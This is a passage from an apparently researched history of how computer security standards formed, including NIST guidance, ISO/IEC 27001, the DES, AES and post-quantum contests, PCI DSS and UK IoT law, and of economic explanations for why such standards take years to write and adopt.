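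NIST had meanwhile written its own version, on the recommendation of a White House review of government. *Generally Accepted Principles and Practices for Securing Information Technology Systems* (SP 800-14), by Swanson and Guttman, was published in September 1996 and set out eight principles and fourteen groups of common practices. The principles are very broad, for example that security should support the organisation's mission and be cost-effective, and that managers should reassess it periodically. NIST adapted them from guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly wealthy countries, had issued in 1992. The practices are more concrete, with checklists on subjects such as passwords, audit trails and risk management.

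SP 800-14 was guidance, so agencies did not have to follow it. Swanson and Guttman wrote that the principles were "not designed to produce specific answers". They also avoided setting a minimum level of security for all systems, and said so when explaining the principle that system owners should tell outside users about the security in place.

The following month, NIST's bulletin *Generally Accepted System Security Principles (GSSPs)* told each community of users to develop its own standard practices, since banks moving money need different controls from competitors sharing computers on a joint project. It also left insurers and juries to decide how far to rely on the principles when assigning blame. The Council's committee had been able to name only one substitute for a forcing function, liability, and NIST chose not to use it.

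Swanson and Guttman called their principles generally accepted on the premise that almost everyone applied them. That premise is hard to reconcile with the Council's complaint, five years earlier, that known techniques were not in use, or with GAO's 1998 review of two and a half years of computer security audits, which found significant weaknesses at all 24 agencies it covered. GAO's *Answers to Posthearing Questions* attributed the weaknesses mainly to agencies not taking the steps needed to implement NIST's standards and guidance effectively. The principles were probably "accepted" in the weak sense that few people disagreed with them.

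In March 1999 the federal advisory board on computer security, which Ware had chaired earlier in the decade, told NIST to do more to set government-wide standards, according to Government Executive's *NIST chided for computer security efforts* (1999). NIST's next contribution was another set of recommendations, *Engineering Principles for Information Technology Security* (2001).

ISSA took over the industry project in 2003. It changed the name again, to Generally Accepted Information Security Principles (GAISP), and announced the relaunch at a security conference in San Francisco. Michael Rasmussen, an analyst at Forrester Research, led the new committee and described the work to Tech Monitor (2003) as writing "the bible for information security". It would have three tiers:

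- Pervasive Principles, for boards and senior managers.
- Broad Functional Principles, for operational managers.
- Detailed Principles, for technical staff, covering matters such as what a firewall needs to do.

The upper two tiers already existed in draft, and members of the group expected to finish the third before the end of 2003.

This time the project had some outside pressure behind it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, made chief executives and auditors answer for financial reports, which were produced on computers. Rasmussen knew of a major auditor that had refused to sign off a client's accounts because the accounting system allowed unprotected remote logins. But the Act did not name GAISP or any other security standard, so companies could choose their own framework. One option was ISO 17799, an international code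 of practice already in print. InternetNews' *IS Group Takes Stewardship of Security Accounting* described GAISP itself as loosely based on that code.

The last known version of GAISP is 3.0, which Indiana University's *Information Security & Privacy Program* dates to 2004. That version still described the three tiers in the future tense. A columnist for Security Today (2015) found the framework and its web domain defunct, and guessed that ISSA had dropped the project between 2004 and 2007. No detailed tier seems to have appeared. Later, three other industry bodies published a short set of principles for security staff. SecurityWeek's headline, *Industry Organizations Issue First Information Security Principles*, suggests that the earlier effort had been largely forgotten.

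By 2015 security managers had many frameworks to choose from. The Security Today columnist named eleven personal favourites and complained of a "littering" of frameworks. The Council's committee had observed a similar situation in building codes.

### What filled the gap

Two documents did much of what the Council had wanted from GSSP, one for organisations in general and one for federal agencies.

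For organisations in general, the successful text came from Britain. The government's trade department worked with companies on a code of practice for managing information security, which the British Standards Institution published as BS 7799 in 1995. A second part, published in 1998, set requirements for how an organisation manages its security, so that an outside auditor could certify the organisation against them. ISO adopted the code of practice as ISO/IEC 17799 in December 2000, and the second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2005. ISO later renumbered the code of practice as ISO/IEC 27002 to place it in the same series.

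The British drafters showed that a code of this kind could be published about four years after the Council's request, when the GSSP committee was still on its second draft. They were not, however, responding to that request.

Unlike GSSP, the British standard gained an examiner through certification, and a customer can require a certificate before signing a contract. Under ISO/IEC 27001, however, each organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to match and justifies any it leaves out, so there is no common minimum and two certified companies can have quite different protections.

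For federal agencies, the change came with the Federal Information Security Management Act, which became law on 17 December 2002. The Act required NIST to write standards for sorting systems by risk and to set minimum security requirements for each category. Agencies could not waive the resulting standards. NIST had 36 months to set the minimum requirements and missed that deadline by about three months.

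The scheme that resulted has three parts:

1. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high according to the harm that a breach would do. NIST set the rules for this in FIPS 199 (February 2004). FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard, the series that can bind agencies.
2. SP 800-53 (February 2005) lists security controls and shows which ones each rating calls for. One control requires a system to limit the number of failed login attempts in a row, and the agency fills in the number.
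3. FIPS 200 (March 2006) sets minimum requirements in seventeen areas and obliges agencies to meet them by applying the controls in SP 800-53. Agencies had one year to comply.

An auditor can check a limit on failed logins in a few minutes, but nobody could so quickly check compliance with a principle that security should be cost-effective.

Splitting the rule between two documents also made it easier to revise. SP 800-53 is guidance and binds agencies only through FIPS 200, which points to whatever version is current. NIST could therefore rewrite the long list of controls without revising the short binding standard. It did so five times from December 2006 to September 2020, though the fifth revision came seven years and five months after the fourth.

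The lags from the Council's request are as follows.

| Step | Date | Time since December 1990 | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSP committee forms | Mid-1992 | About 1½ years | Nobody |
| BS 7799 | 1995 | About 4 years | Nobody |
| SP 800-14 | September 1996 | 5 years 9 months | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 17799 | December 2000 | 10 years | Nobody |
| Federal Information Security Management Act | December 2002 | 12 years | Federal agencies |
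| SP 800-53 | February 2005 | 14 years 2 months | Nobody until FIPS 200 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | October 2005 | 14 years 10 months | Organisations seeking a certificate |
| FIPS 200 | March 2006 | 15 years 3 months | Federal agencies |
| Deadline to comply with FIPS 200 | March 2007 | 16 years 3 months | Federal agencies |

The best figure for the lag to a mandatory baseline is fifteen years and three months, but it is open to dispute. OMB had already set a baseline in 1985, before the Council's request, though it consisted mostly of management duties, such as making someone responsible for each system and writing a security plan, and gave no list of controls comparable to SP 800-53. On the Council's own terms, however, the wait was not over even when FIPS 200 took effect. The Council wanted principles for commercial systems as well, but FIPS 200 covers only federal systems outside national security,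 including those that contractors run for agencies, and Congress had passed no general equivalent for private companies.

After Congress set a deadline, NIST took a little over three years to produce the requirements. The twelve years before Congress acted were spent on drafts and guidance that nobody had to follow.

### Systems shipped with security switched on

The Council's second recommendation was a list of short-term steps that relied on existing technology. One step, which needed no new research or foundation, asked vendors to ship systems "with security features turned on", so that customers would have to take explicit action to disable them. This would help because many customers never change a product's default settings.

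Some vendors eventually did what the Council had requested, for their own reasons. Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001 with a built-in firewall that was off by default. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines unprotected by a firewall. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default with an update in August 2004, thirteen years and eight months after the Council's request.

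A general legal duty took much longer. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022, and it entered into force on 10 December 2024. It covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or a network. Where their own risk assessment shows it to be relevant, manufacturers must supply these products in a secure-by-default configuration and let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Fines for breaking the Act's essential requirements can be up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

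The duty is a performance standard, and the Commission has asked European standards bodies for harmonised standards that specify how to meet it. There is no evidence that the Act's drafters had the Council's 1990 wording in mind, but the two requests are similar enough to justify measuring the time between them.

The Act entered into force 34 years after the December 1990 call. Manufacturers do not have to comply with its secure-by-default duty until 11 December 2027, 37 years after the call. Of those 37 years, 31 years and nine months passed before the Commission proposed the rule, and the period from proposal to compliance is just under five years and three months.

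## Which computing standards formed faster, and what did they have in common?

Some standards for encryption, database speed tests, payment-card security and internet-connected household devices went from request to publication in two to eight years. The Orange Book came ten years and ten months after the Anderson report, and the mandatory federal baseline that served part of the purpose of the 1990 principles came more than fifteen years after the Council's request.

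### Encryption algorithms chosen by open call

An encryption algorithm scrambles data with a key, a secret number that only the sender and receiver should know. Both must use the same algorithm, so equipment from different suppliers needs a common standard to work together.

The search for the first US encryption standard began on 15 May 1973, when the National Bureau of Standards published *Cryptographic Algorithms for Protecting Computer Data During Transmission and Dormant Storage*, a notice inviting proposals from anyone. According to the OTA, a research office of Congress, few people answered and none of the proposals was suitable. The bureau asked again on 27 August 1974, and IBM, which had already done much work on encryption, submitted the winning algorithm. The bureau's *Data Encryption Standard* (1977), or DES, is dated 15 January 1977, 44 months after the first call and 29 after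 the second. A later history, NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, gives the issue date as 23 November 1977, but the date on the standard's own cover is better evidence.

DES keys had 56 bits, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and critics thought that was too few. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that participants at a 1977 workshop found 56 bits acceptable but thought 64 would have been better, and that the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman kept challenging the choice.

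The government quickly produced one possible successor, but it was unpopular. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced SKIPJACK, a secret algorithm built into a tamper-resistant chip, with a system that let government agents recover the keys under a court order. NIST published the matching Escrowed Encryption Standard in 1994, at most twenty months later. Five invited experts examined SKIPJACK and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds about the scheme. Manufacturers expected foreign customers to refuse the chip, and in 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery system. By 2001 the government had almost entirely abandoned the scheme.

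Smid, who led NIST's work on the next standard, concluded from this that an algorithm designed and judged inside government would struggle to win consensus. NIST also had no money for outside research. It decided to run a contest that offered entrants only recognition and publishable papers.

NIST began the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 2 January 1997 by publishing draft requirements for comment. In April, 73 people met to discuss them and settled on key lengths of 128 and 256 bits. NIST issued the formal call on 12 September, giving entrants nine months to submit a full description, working source code, an analysis of known attacks and a statement about patents. It received 21 packages and accepted 15, from ten countries.

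NIST then published all 15 candidates and invited everyone to break them. Few academic cryptographers had come to the first workshop, so NIST held its later conferences next to ones they already attended. By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the candidates. Attendees filled in a form on which designs should go forward. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. NIST treated the vote as unofficial, but the five finalists it chose were the top five in the vote.

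The second round concentrated on the finalists' speed in hardware and on their safety margins. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step many times, and the safety margin is the number of repetitions, or rounds, beyond the most that anyone has managed to attack. At the last conference, in April 2000, a panel of finalists' designers each had to name the best rival entry. Rijmen picked RC6, and the other four picked Rijndael, provided it had 18 or more rounds. NIST announced Rijndael as the winner on 2 October 2000 without adding rounds. A change would have made much of the published analysis useless, and there was little agreement on the right number. Some commenters on the draft wanted two more rounds and another suggested 114, according to the Federal Register (2001).

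None of the comments on the draft opposed adopting AES. NIST's *AES Development* dates the final standard to 26 November 2001, 50 months after the formal call.

NIST has reused this procedure twice, and it took much longer both times. The first reuse was for a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint that should change if the file does. Researchers published serious attacks on NIST's SHA-1 hash function in 2004 and 2005. According to NIST's *SHA-3 Project* (2017), the agency opened a competition for a new hash function on 2 November 2007 and chose Keccak on 2 October 2012. It received 64 entries. NIST published the standard on 5 August 2015, 93 months after the call. Turning the winning design into a standard took 34 of those months, compared with 14 for AES. NIST's *SHA-3 Standardization* records that the agency spent much of 2013 discussing its plans with the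 designers and other cryptographers, and did not release a draft until May 2014.

It could afford to wait. An older family, SHA-2, remained unbroken, and NIST (2015) described SHA-3 as a backup in case that changed.

The second reuse was for public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a key over an open line and lets a reader check who signed a document. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods in common use. NIST called for replacements on 20 December 2016, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *NIST FIPS 203, 204, and 205 Finalized*. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standards* (2024) reports that the agency received 82 submissions and accepted 69, narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020, and chose four after the third round. NIST published standards for three of the four on 13 August 2024, 92 months after the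 call, and was still working on the fourth in December 2025.

NIST again preferred an analysed design to a possibly better one. It declined a proposed change to the key-agreement method that would have made some implementations more efficient, because the community had not evaluated the altered version enough.

### How long the old algorithm stays in use

An old algorithm can stay in use after a new one is published. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers took 96 days to find a DES key by trying one key after another. In 1998 a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours. The next year NIST told agencies to move old systems to Triple DES, a stopgap that runs DES three times on each block of data.

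NIST withdrew DES in May 2005, three and a half years after AES came out. NIST (2023) set 31 December 2023 as the last day agencies could use Triple DES to protect new data, 22 years and one month after AES. They may still use it to read old files.

AES spread steadily. NIST's testing programme validated 45 implementations in 2002, 274 in 2010 and 1,057 in 2018. These figures count products that passed a test, so they are better evidence of what vendors offered than of what customers used.

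NIST expects the quantum-resistant algorithms to spread slowly too. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standard to full integration, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, because vendors have to build an algorithm into products, and agencies have to buy those products and fit them into existing systems. Replacing Triple DES took more than 20 years.

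Under the plan, owners of data may use the vulnerable methods at their own risk after 2030, and NIST's standards will prohibit them after 2035. An executive order signed in June 2026 sets stricter deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems, which need the new key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and the new signatures by the end of 2031, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report*. Switching late puts today's secrets at risk because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it when they have a quantum computer.

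### Database speed tests

In the 1980s, makers of database systems competed on how many transactions their machines could process per second. In April 1985 the trade magazine *Datamation* published an article by Jim Gray of Tandem Computers and colleagues that proposed a common test, DebitCredit, modelled on a bank's deposits and withdrawals. The test measured cost as well as speed, which was unusual then.

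Between 1985 and 1988, vendors often deleted key requirements from the DebitCredit test to improve their results, according to a history by the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Rivals responded with their own claims, and vague points in the test's definition made the figures impossible to compare. A company that ran the whole test would have looked slower than one that left out the hard parts, so even the vendors had a reason to want someone to enforce the rules.

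Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) on 10 August 1988, as TPC's *Omri Serlin* (2001) recounts. The council adopted two rules that Gray had introduced in another benchmark. An independent auditor would check each result, and the vendor would publish a full report of how it ran the test.

The council's first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transaction Processing Performance Council*, 15 months after the founding meeting and four years and seven months after Gray's article. The council could work quickly because the industry already largely agreed on DebitCredit and needed a way to stop cheating. No law required anyone to run TPC-A, but a vendor that wanted to advertise a TPC-A score had to accept the audit.

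### Payment cards

Visa and MasterCard each started a security programme for shops, banks and payment processors in 2001, according to O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*. Visa's may be older, since the payment company PayJunction dates it to October 1999. The obvious motive was fraud, and PayJunction cites an estimate that online fraud came to $1.5 billion in 2000.

A shop that took both cards had to satisfy both programmes. The two companies combined their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The payment processor Worldpay dates its first version to December 2004. Visa's *Security Standards* lists the standard's twelve requirements, including installing and maintaining a firewall and changing the default passwords that come with equipment.

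The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) became binding almost as soon as it existed. Visa built it into its programme in 2004, and any business that wanted to accept cards had to comply. Card companies set conditions for the banks that handle card payments, and the banks include those conditions in their contracts with shops. On 7 September 2006, a new council founded by five card companies took over the standard, but Visa continued to enforce its own programme.

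The people who wrote the rules did not need to reach consensus with the merchants, who had most of the work to do. That saved time but may also have lost the rule writers some goodwill. The publication date does not show how many shops complied in 2004, and small ones in particular may have taken years.

### Connected household devices

In October 2016, attackers used Mirai, a program that took over poorly protected connected devices, to flood internet companies with traffic and disrupt service across the US East Coast. The Atlantic Council's *Securing the consumer internet of things* points out that the techniques had been known and easily preventable for decades.

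The British government responded with the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), published by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). A draft appeared that March and the final text on 14 October, two years after the attack. Most of its thirteen guidelines state results to achieve.

The code's writers could move fast because they were mainly choosing from existing advice. A slide deck by Pandza (2018), a department official, matched the first guideline, which rules out default passwords, to 39 recommendations from 13 organisations. The lead author wrote in *Security change for good in the Internet of Things* (2018) that the code contained "nothing truly ground-breaking".

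The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Making any of it compulsory took longer. The government planned to move the code into law gradually, and *Stepping up action on IoT insecurity* describes the options it consulted on. One would have required retailers to sell only products with a security label. Another would have required compliance with only the first three guidelines, and a third would have required a label showing compliance with all thirteen.

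Parliament adopted something close to the three-guideline option, without the label. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received royal assent in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may no longer ship products with a universal default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long a product will receive security updates. Card companies had been telling shops to change default passwords since December 2004, more than 19 years before the Act's duties applied to the manufacturers that set them.

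### The cases side by side

| Standard | Call or trigger | Published | Required | Lag to publication | Lag to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Open call, 15 May 1973 | 15 January 1977 | July 1977, US agencies | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months |
| AES | Open call, 12 September 1997 | 26 November 2001 | 26 May 2002, US agencies | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 8 months |
| SHA-3 | Open call, 2 November 2007 | 5 August 2015 | None; agencies may use SHA-2 | 7 years 9 months | |
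| Post-quantum (first three) | Open call, 20 December 2016 | 13 August 2024 | 31 December 2030, key agreement on the most sensitive US agency systems | 7 years 8 months | 14 years |
| TPC-A | Gray's article, April 1985 | November 1989 | None | 4 years 7 months | |
| PCI DSS | Separate card programmes, 2001 | December 2004 | December 2004, businesses taking cards | 3 to 4 years | 3 to 4 years |
| UK device code | Mirai, October 2016 | 14 October 2018 | 29 April 2024, three guidelines | 2 years | 7 years 6 months |
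| ETSI EN 303 645 | Mirai, October 2016 | June 2020 | Through the same UK law, in part | 3 years 8 months | 7 years 6 months |

The rows start from different kinds of events. The four encryption lags are measured from when the standards body had already decided to act, which makes them look shorter. NIST said in its December 1993 review of DES that it would consider alternatives, and AES arrived seven years and 11 months later. Counted from the 1977 workshop, where participants would have preferred a longer key, AES took 24 years. The card standard has no dated public call, so its 2001 starting point only marks the year when there were two sets of rules to merge.

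DES and AES were required only in a limited sense. An agency had to use DES only if it decided that its data needed encryption, and the head of the agency could waive the requirement. After 2002 an agency could still use Triple DES in place of AES.

### Three possible explanations

Many of the standards in the table have results that someone can check by test. A laboratory can feed a known message and key into an AES product and see whether the right output comes out, and an auditor can watch a TPC-A run. An inspector can also use the product and the manufacturer's website to check compliance with the three British rules that became law.

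A test can show that a product follows an algorithm, but not that the algorithm is strong, which is the property people care about. A contest addresses this by giving many skilled people a reason to attack each design, then choosing one that survived with a margin of safety. This takes years, which may be why the larger SHA-3 and post-quantum contests ran longer than the AES contest. SHA-3 products are as easy to test as AES products, yet the SHA-3 standard took almost twice as long.

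The faster standards had a body with the power to impose them, though that power seems to matter much more after publication than before it. The card companies could enforce their standard as soon as they published it, because anyone who refused lost the ability to take cards. DES and AES took effect for agencies six months after publication. In Britain the gap between publication and enforcement was five and a half years, although Parliament could have legislated at any point.

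Authority does little to explain how quickly people write a standard. The TPC had no authority over anyone and finished its first benchmark in 15 months. The Escrowed Encryption Standard had White House backing and was published within 20 months, but buyers did not want it. The President can set a deadline for agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, but the deadline still has to allow time to replace equipment.

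**Narrow scope** is the shared feature that best fits the faster standards. Each covers one algorithm, one kind of transaction, one kind of data or one class of product. The Orange Book, by contrast, had a powerful sponsor and official examiners but tried to cover whole operating systems at seven levels of trust.

PCI DSS does not fit well with the idea that narrow standards form faster. Its twelve requirements cover much of ordinary computer security, and it is narrow only in the data it protects and the businesses it applies to. The two slow contests don't fit well either, because a hash function is about as narrow a subject as a standard can have. Some of the time that a narrow scope appears to save is also just moved to other documents. NIST left padding, the rule for filling out a message that is too short, out of the AES standard and promised to address it elsewhere. With the post-quantum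 standards, it put off guidance on safe use and on the transition. People need those documents too, but the lag does not include the time spent writing them.

The quick standards also usually started from something that already existed, such as IBM's algorithm, the DebitCredit test, two card programmes or published advice on passwords. This may matter as much as the other three features. The post-quantum contest, which had to test newer mathematics, was slow.

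This evidence isn't strong, because there are only eight rows, two of which cover the same devices and four of which come from a single agency with the same habits. The three features also tend to occur together, so their effects can't be separated in this sample. Like any history of finished standards, it also doesn't show how often narrow, testable proposals with powerful backers fail. The Escrowed Encryption Standard, the one failure in this section, had all three features.

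## Why do standards in computing take so long to write and to be adopted?

Standards bodies usually take two to four years to write a computing standard, which explains only part of the ten to fifteen years that passed before the Orange Book and the federal baseline. Much of the rest passed before anyone with money or authority started writing. Adoption after publication is also slow, because buyers often have little reason to follow the standard. Some of the delay may be useful, since an early standard can lock in a bad design.

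### ISO's stages and time limits

ISO shares a rulebook with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical standards. Most of the votes belong to national standards bodies. Those that have promised to take an active part in a committee are its participating members. Under the current edition, ISO/IEC (2026), a standard goes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Default period |
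|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds must agree, and at least four or five must name experts | 12-week ballot |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a draft | No ballot |
| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts until the chair finds consensus | 8 weeks per draft, up to 16 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and can still ask for technical changes | 12-week ballot |
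| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

A draft passes the enquiry and approval ballots if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee stage is optional, and a draft that needs no technical changes after the enquiry ballot goes straight to publication.

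Once members have approved a proposal, the ballots and comment periods take 26 weeks at their default lengths, and the paperwork can add 50 more weeks. A committee's secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the enquiry draft and another 16 after the vote to prepare the final text. The central office then has 12 weeks to send the text out for approval and six to publish it.

According to an ISO planning chart, a committee chooses a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from when members approve the proposal. The committee has about 23 months to prepare the enquiry draft on the 36-month track and about 11 on the 24-month track. The last 13 months are the same on both, so choosing the shorter track mostly saves time on the writing. A committee can also go faster by skipping stages, and *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives nine months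 as the shortest path. Another ISO chart, undated but apparently older, offered tracks of two, three and four years.

The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. The 36 months don't include the 24 months a topic can spend on the programme as a "preliminary" item before anyone formally proposes it, or the proposal ballot, which takes about three months. The rules therefore allow a project to run for six years and three months before its final vote. These limits don't show how long a typical project takes.

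Objectors can also slow a draft under consensus rules. If two participating members disagree with the secretariat's plan for a committee draft, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, but they decide whether the opposition meets that description, and the objectors have no veto.

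### Measured delays at the IETF

In 2000 the IETF had a reputation for speed. Rada (2000), in *Sharing Standards*, asked why the IETF could reach agreement in months when ISO took years. The IETF keeps dated public records of its drafts, so researchers have been able to check how long its work takes.

An IETF working group revises a draft until its chair finds "rough consensus", which means a clearly dominant view with well over 51 percent support. A steering group then reviews the text, and the IETF publishes it as an RFC ("request for comments"). Some RFCs are standards, while others only give information or describe an experiment. These others go through the same review but don't receive the IETF's endorsement.

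In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe tested whether commercial rivalry slows committees down by comparing Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) drafts that became standards with drafts that became other RFCs. Of the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups took up from 1993 to 2003, he analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Those that became standards took 774 days on average from first draft to last revision, and those that became other RFCs took 595.

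During this period the internet opened to commerce, and the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about half to more than 80 percent. Simcoe measured the change in each working group with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of company addresses on the group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared. The non-standard RFCs served as a comparison group because they face the same slow chairs and overworked reviewers, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to comply with.

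As the company share rose, standards took longer, but other RFCs did not. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, so the 30-point rise of the 1990s added about eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he corrected for contested standards that authors had turned into informational documents. The effect was largest for applications, where companies were launching new products, and close to zero for some lower layers of the network, where the main protocols were already settled.

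Rivalry explains only part of the slowdown, however. The time to finish a standard grew by about 49 days a year over the period, and the time to finish documents that companies had no reason to fight over grew by 31, more than half as much. In Simcoe's regression, which adjusts for other differences between documents, rivalry accounts for a larger share of the slowdown than this comparison suggests.

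The IETF has since become even slower. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) studied 5,707 RFCs published from 2001 to 2020 for which they had detailed records. The average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Later RFCs also went through more drafts, cited more earlier documents and placed more requirements on implementers, which suggests that complexity caused part of the delay.

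The 2001 figure may be too low. It is well below Simcoe's averages for the same era, even though Simcoe measured a shorter period, from when a working group takes up a draft to the last revision. McQuistin and colleagues counted every type of RFC, which explains some of the gap. The database dates from the early 2000s and has few records of earlier work, so it may also lack some of the first drafts.

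*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021; RFC 8963) traces the histories of 20 RFCs, chosen at random from the 209 published that year, with help from their authors. The RFCs took three years and four months on average. Working groups used two years and ten months of that, review by the wider IETF took three to four months, and editing and production took about the same. Huitema warns that 20 documents are too few for exact ratios.

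| Study | Documents | Clock | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simcoe | Standards first drafted 1993–2003 | First working-group draft to last revision | 2 years 1 month |
| McQuistin and colleagues | All RFCs published in 2001 | First draft to publication | 1 year 3 months |
| McQuistin and colleagues | All RFCs published in 2020 | First draft to publication | 3 years 2 months |
| Huitema | 20 RFCs from 2018 | First draft to publication | 3 years 4 months |

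Huitema found that version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, took almost four years and four months and went through 29 drafts. Participants built several working versions while researchers checked the design mathematically. Tests on real networks then exposed problems when the text was nearly ready, and fixing them took more time.

Even a ten-page document advising against two obsolete encryption methods in the Kerberos login system, one of them Triple DES, took 18 months. For most of one 280-day stretch, it waited for the steering group to decide how to classify an older document, and nobody was actively pushing for a decision. It then spent 99 days in final checks, mainly because one author was busy with other IETF duties.

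### The war of attrition

Economists call the kind of rivalry that Simcoe measured a war of attrition. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner applied the idea to standards committees in 1988. In their model, two firms each want the committee to adopt their own design, and either can block the other's. Delay costs both of them money, and the dispute ends when one gives in.

Suppose that winning is worth 10 more than losing, and that each firm loses 0.5 for every month of delay. A firm that waits another month gives up 0.5 for some chance of gaining 10 if its rival concedes. If that chance is above 5 percent, the firm should never concede, and if it is below 5 percent, the firm should concede at once. The contest can continue only if each firm expects its rival to concede at a rate of exactly 0.05 a month.

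The firms also can't fix their exit dates in advance, because a rival who knew the date would wait for it, so each has to be unpredictable. Either firm may give in, and the fight ends at a combined rate of 0.1 a month, so the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 months. The chance that it lasts longer than 20 months is about 14 percent.

If the prize is worth 20 instead of 10, each firm concedes at a rate of only 0.025 a month and the expected wait doubles to 20 months. If the prize stays at 10 but each month of delay costs 1, the expected wait falls to five months. In the original example, each firm expects to spend 5 on delay, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

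Farrell and Simcoe later added private information, so that each firm knows the quality of its own design better than its rival does. A firm with a better design has more to gain and tends to hold out longer, so delay helps the committee pick the better one. Whether the improvement is worth the wait depends on how different the designs are.

In the model, a fight can end early if everyone can see that one firm has far more resources or a much better design, because the other may as well give in immediately. Firms can also win over opponents, for example by promising to license their patents cheaply. Simcoe found that standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, possibly because those authors had less to offer in return.

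Several of the faster standards in the previous section didn't involve this kind of fight. The eight founders of the Transaction Processing Performance Council already largely agreed on the test. NIST let everyone criticise the candidates for AES but made the choice itself, so no contestant could block the winner. The card companies didn't need the merchants' agreement.

But a war of attrition needs two sides that both want a standard, so it explains little about the years after 1990 when nobody would fund the National Research Council's foundation, or about the agencies that didn't use NIST's guidance. In both cases, the people who had to pay for security saw little to gain from it.

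### Weak demand for security

A National Research Council committee interviewed hardware and software vendors for *Computers at Risk*. Its chapter *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports their complaint that customers listed the security features they would like but almost never refused to buy a product without them. A firm that introduced a secure product first could charge extra for only a year or two before customers expected the same features from everyone. Some shops avoided stocking security products because the subject put buyers off.

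Federal agencies were no more consistent in the security they asked for. Of the 30 requests for bids from 1989 that the committee collected, five stated no security requirements, 13 required some control over who could open which files, and six required audit records. This sample is small, and the committee admitted that data on the whole market were poor and that it relied heavily on its members' experience.

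Evaluation came too late to help many buyers. A computer product took three to six years from development to release, and evaluators often issued a rating after the vendor had replaced the product. In 1985 the database company Sybase began work on a secure database intended for the Orange Book's B1 class. It released the product in February 1990, while the evaluation centre was still reviewing its criteria for databases. The committee expected the Air Force to use the product for a year before any official opinion appeared.

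Export law discouraged vendors from seeking high security ratings. The government reviewed every foreign sale of a system that was, or could be, rated B3 or above. It had approved all of the roughly 15 applications it received each year. But big computer companies earned half or more of their revenue abroad, and the delay and uncertainty of review kept them from building that level of security into mainstream products.

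A buyer with enough money could overcome some of these obstacles. An encrypting telephone is useless unless the person at the other end has one too, so nobody wants to buy the first. The National Security Agency brought vendors into the design of the STU-III, an encrypting telephone, and the Defense Department bought several thousand, mostly to lend to its contractors. The price fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000. The first phones arrived less than three years after the contracts, though years of research came first.

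### Incentives and liability

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force report), gave a more general explanation in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), where he argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. In *Security Economics*, an account of how the argument took shape, he recalls writing to the economist Hal Varian about failures that happen "because people don't understand the underlying network economics".

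Standards in computing take a long time to write and adopt partly because buyers can't judge quality. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces the usual example, from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and 50 are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will offer at most the average, $1,500. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $1,000.

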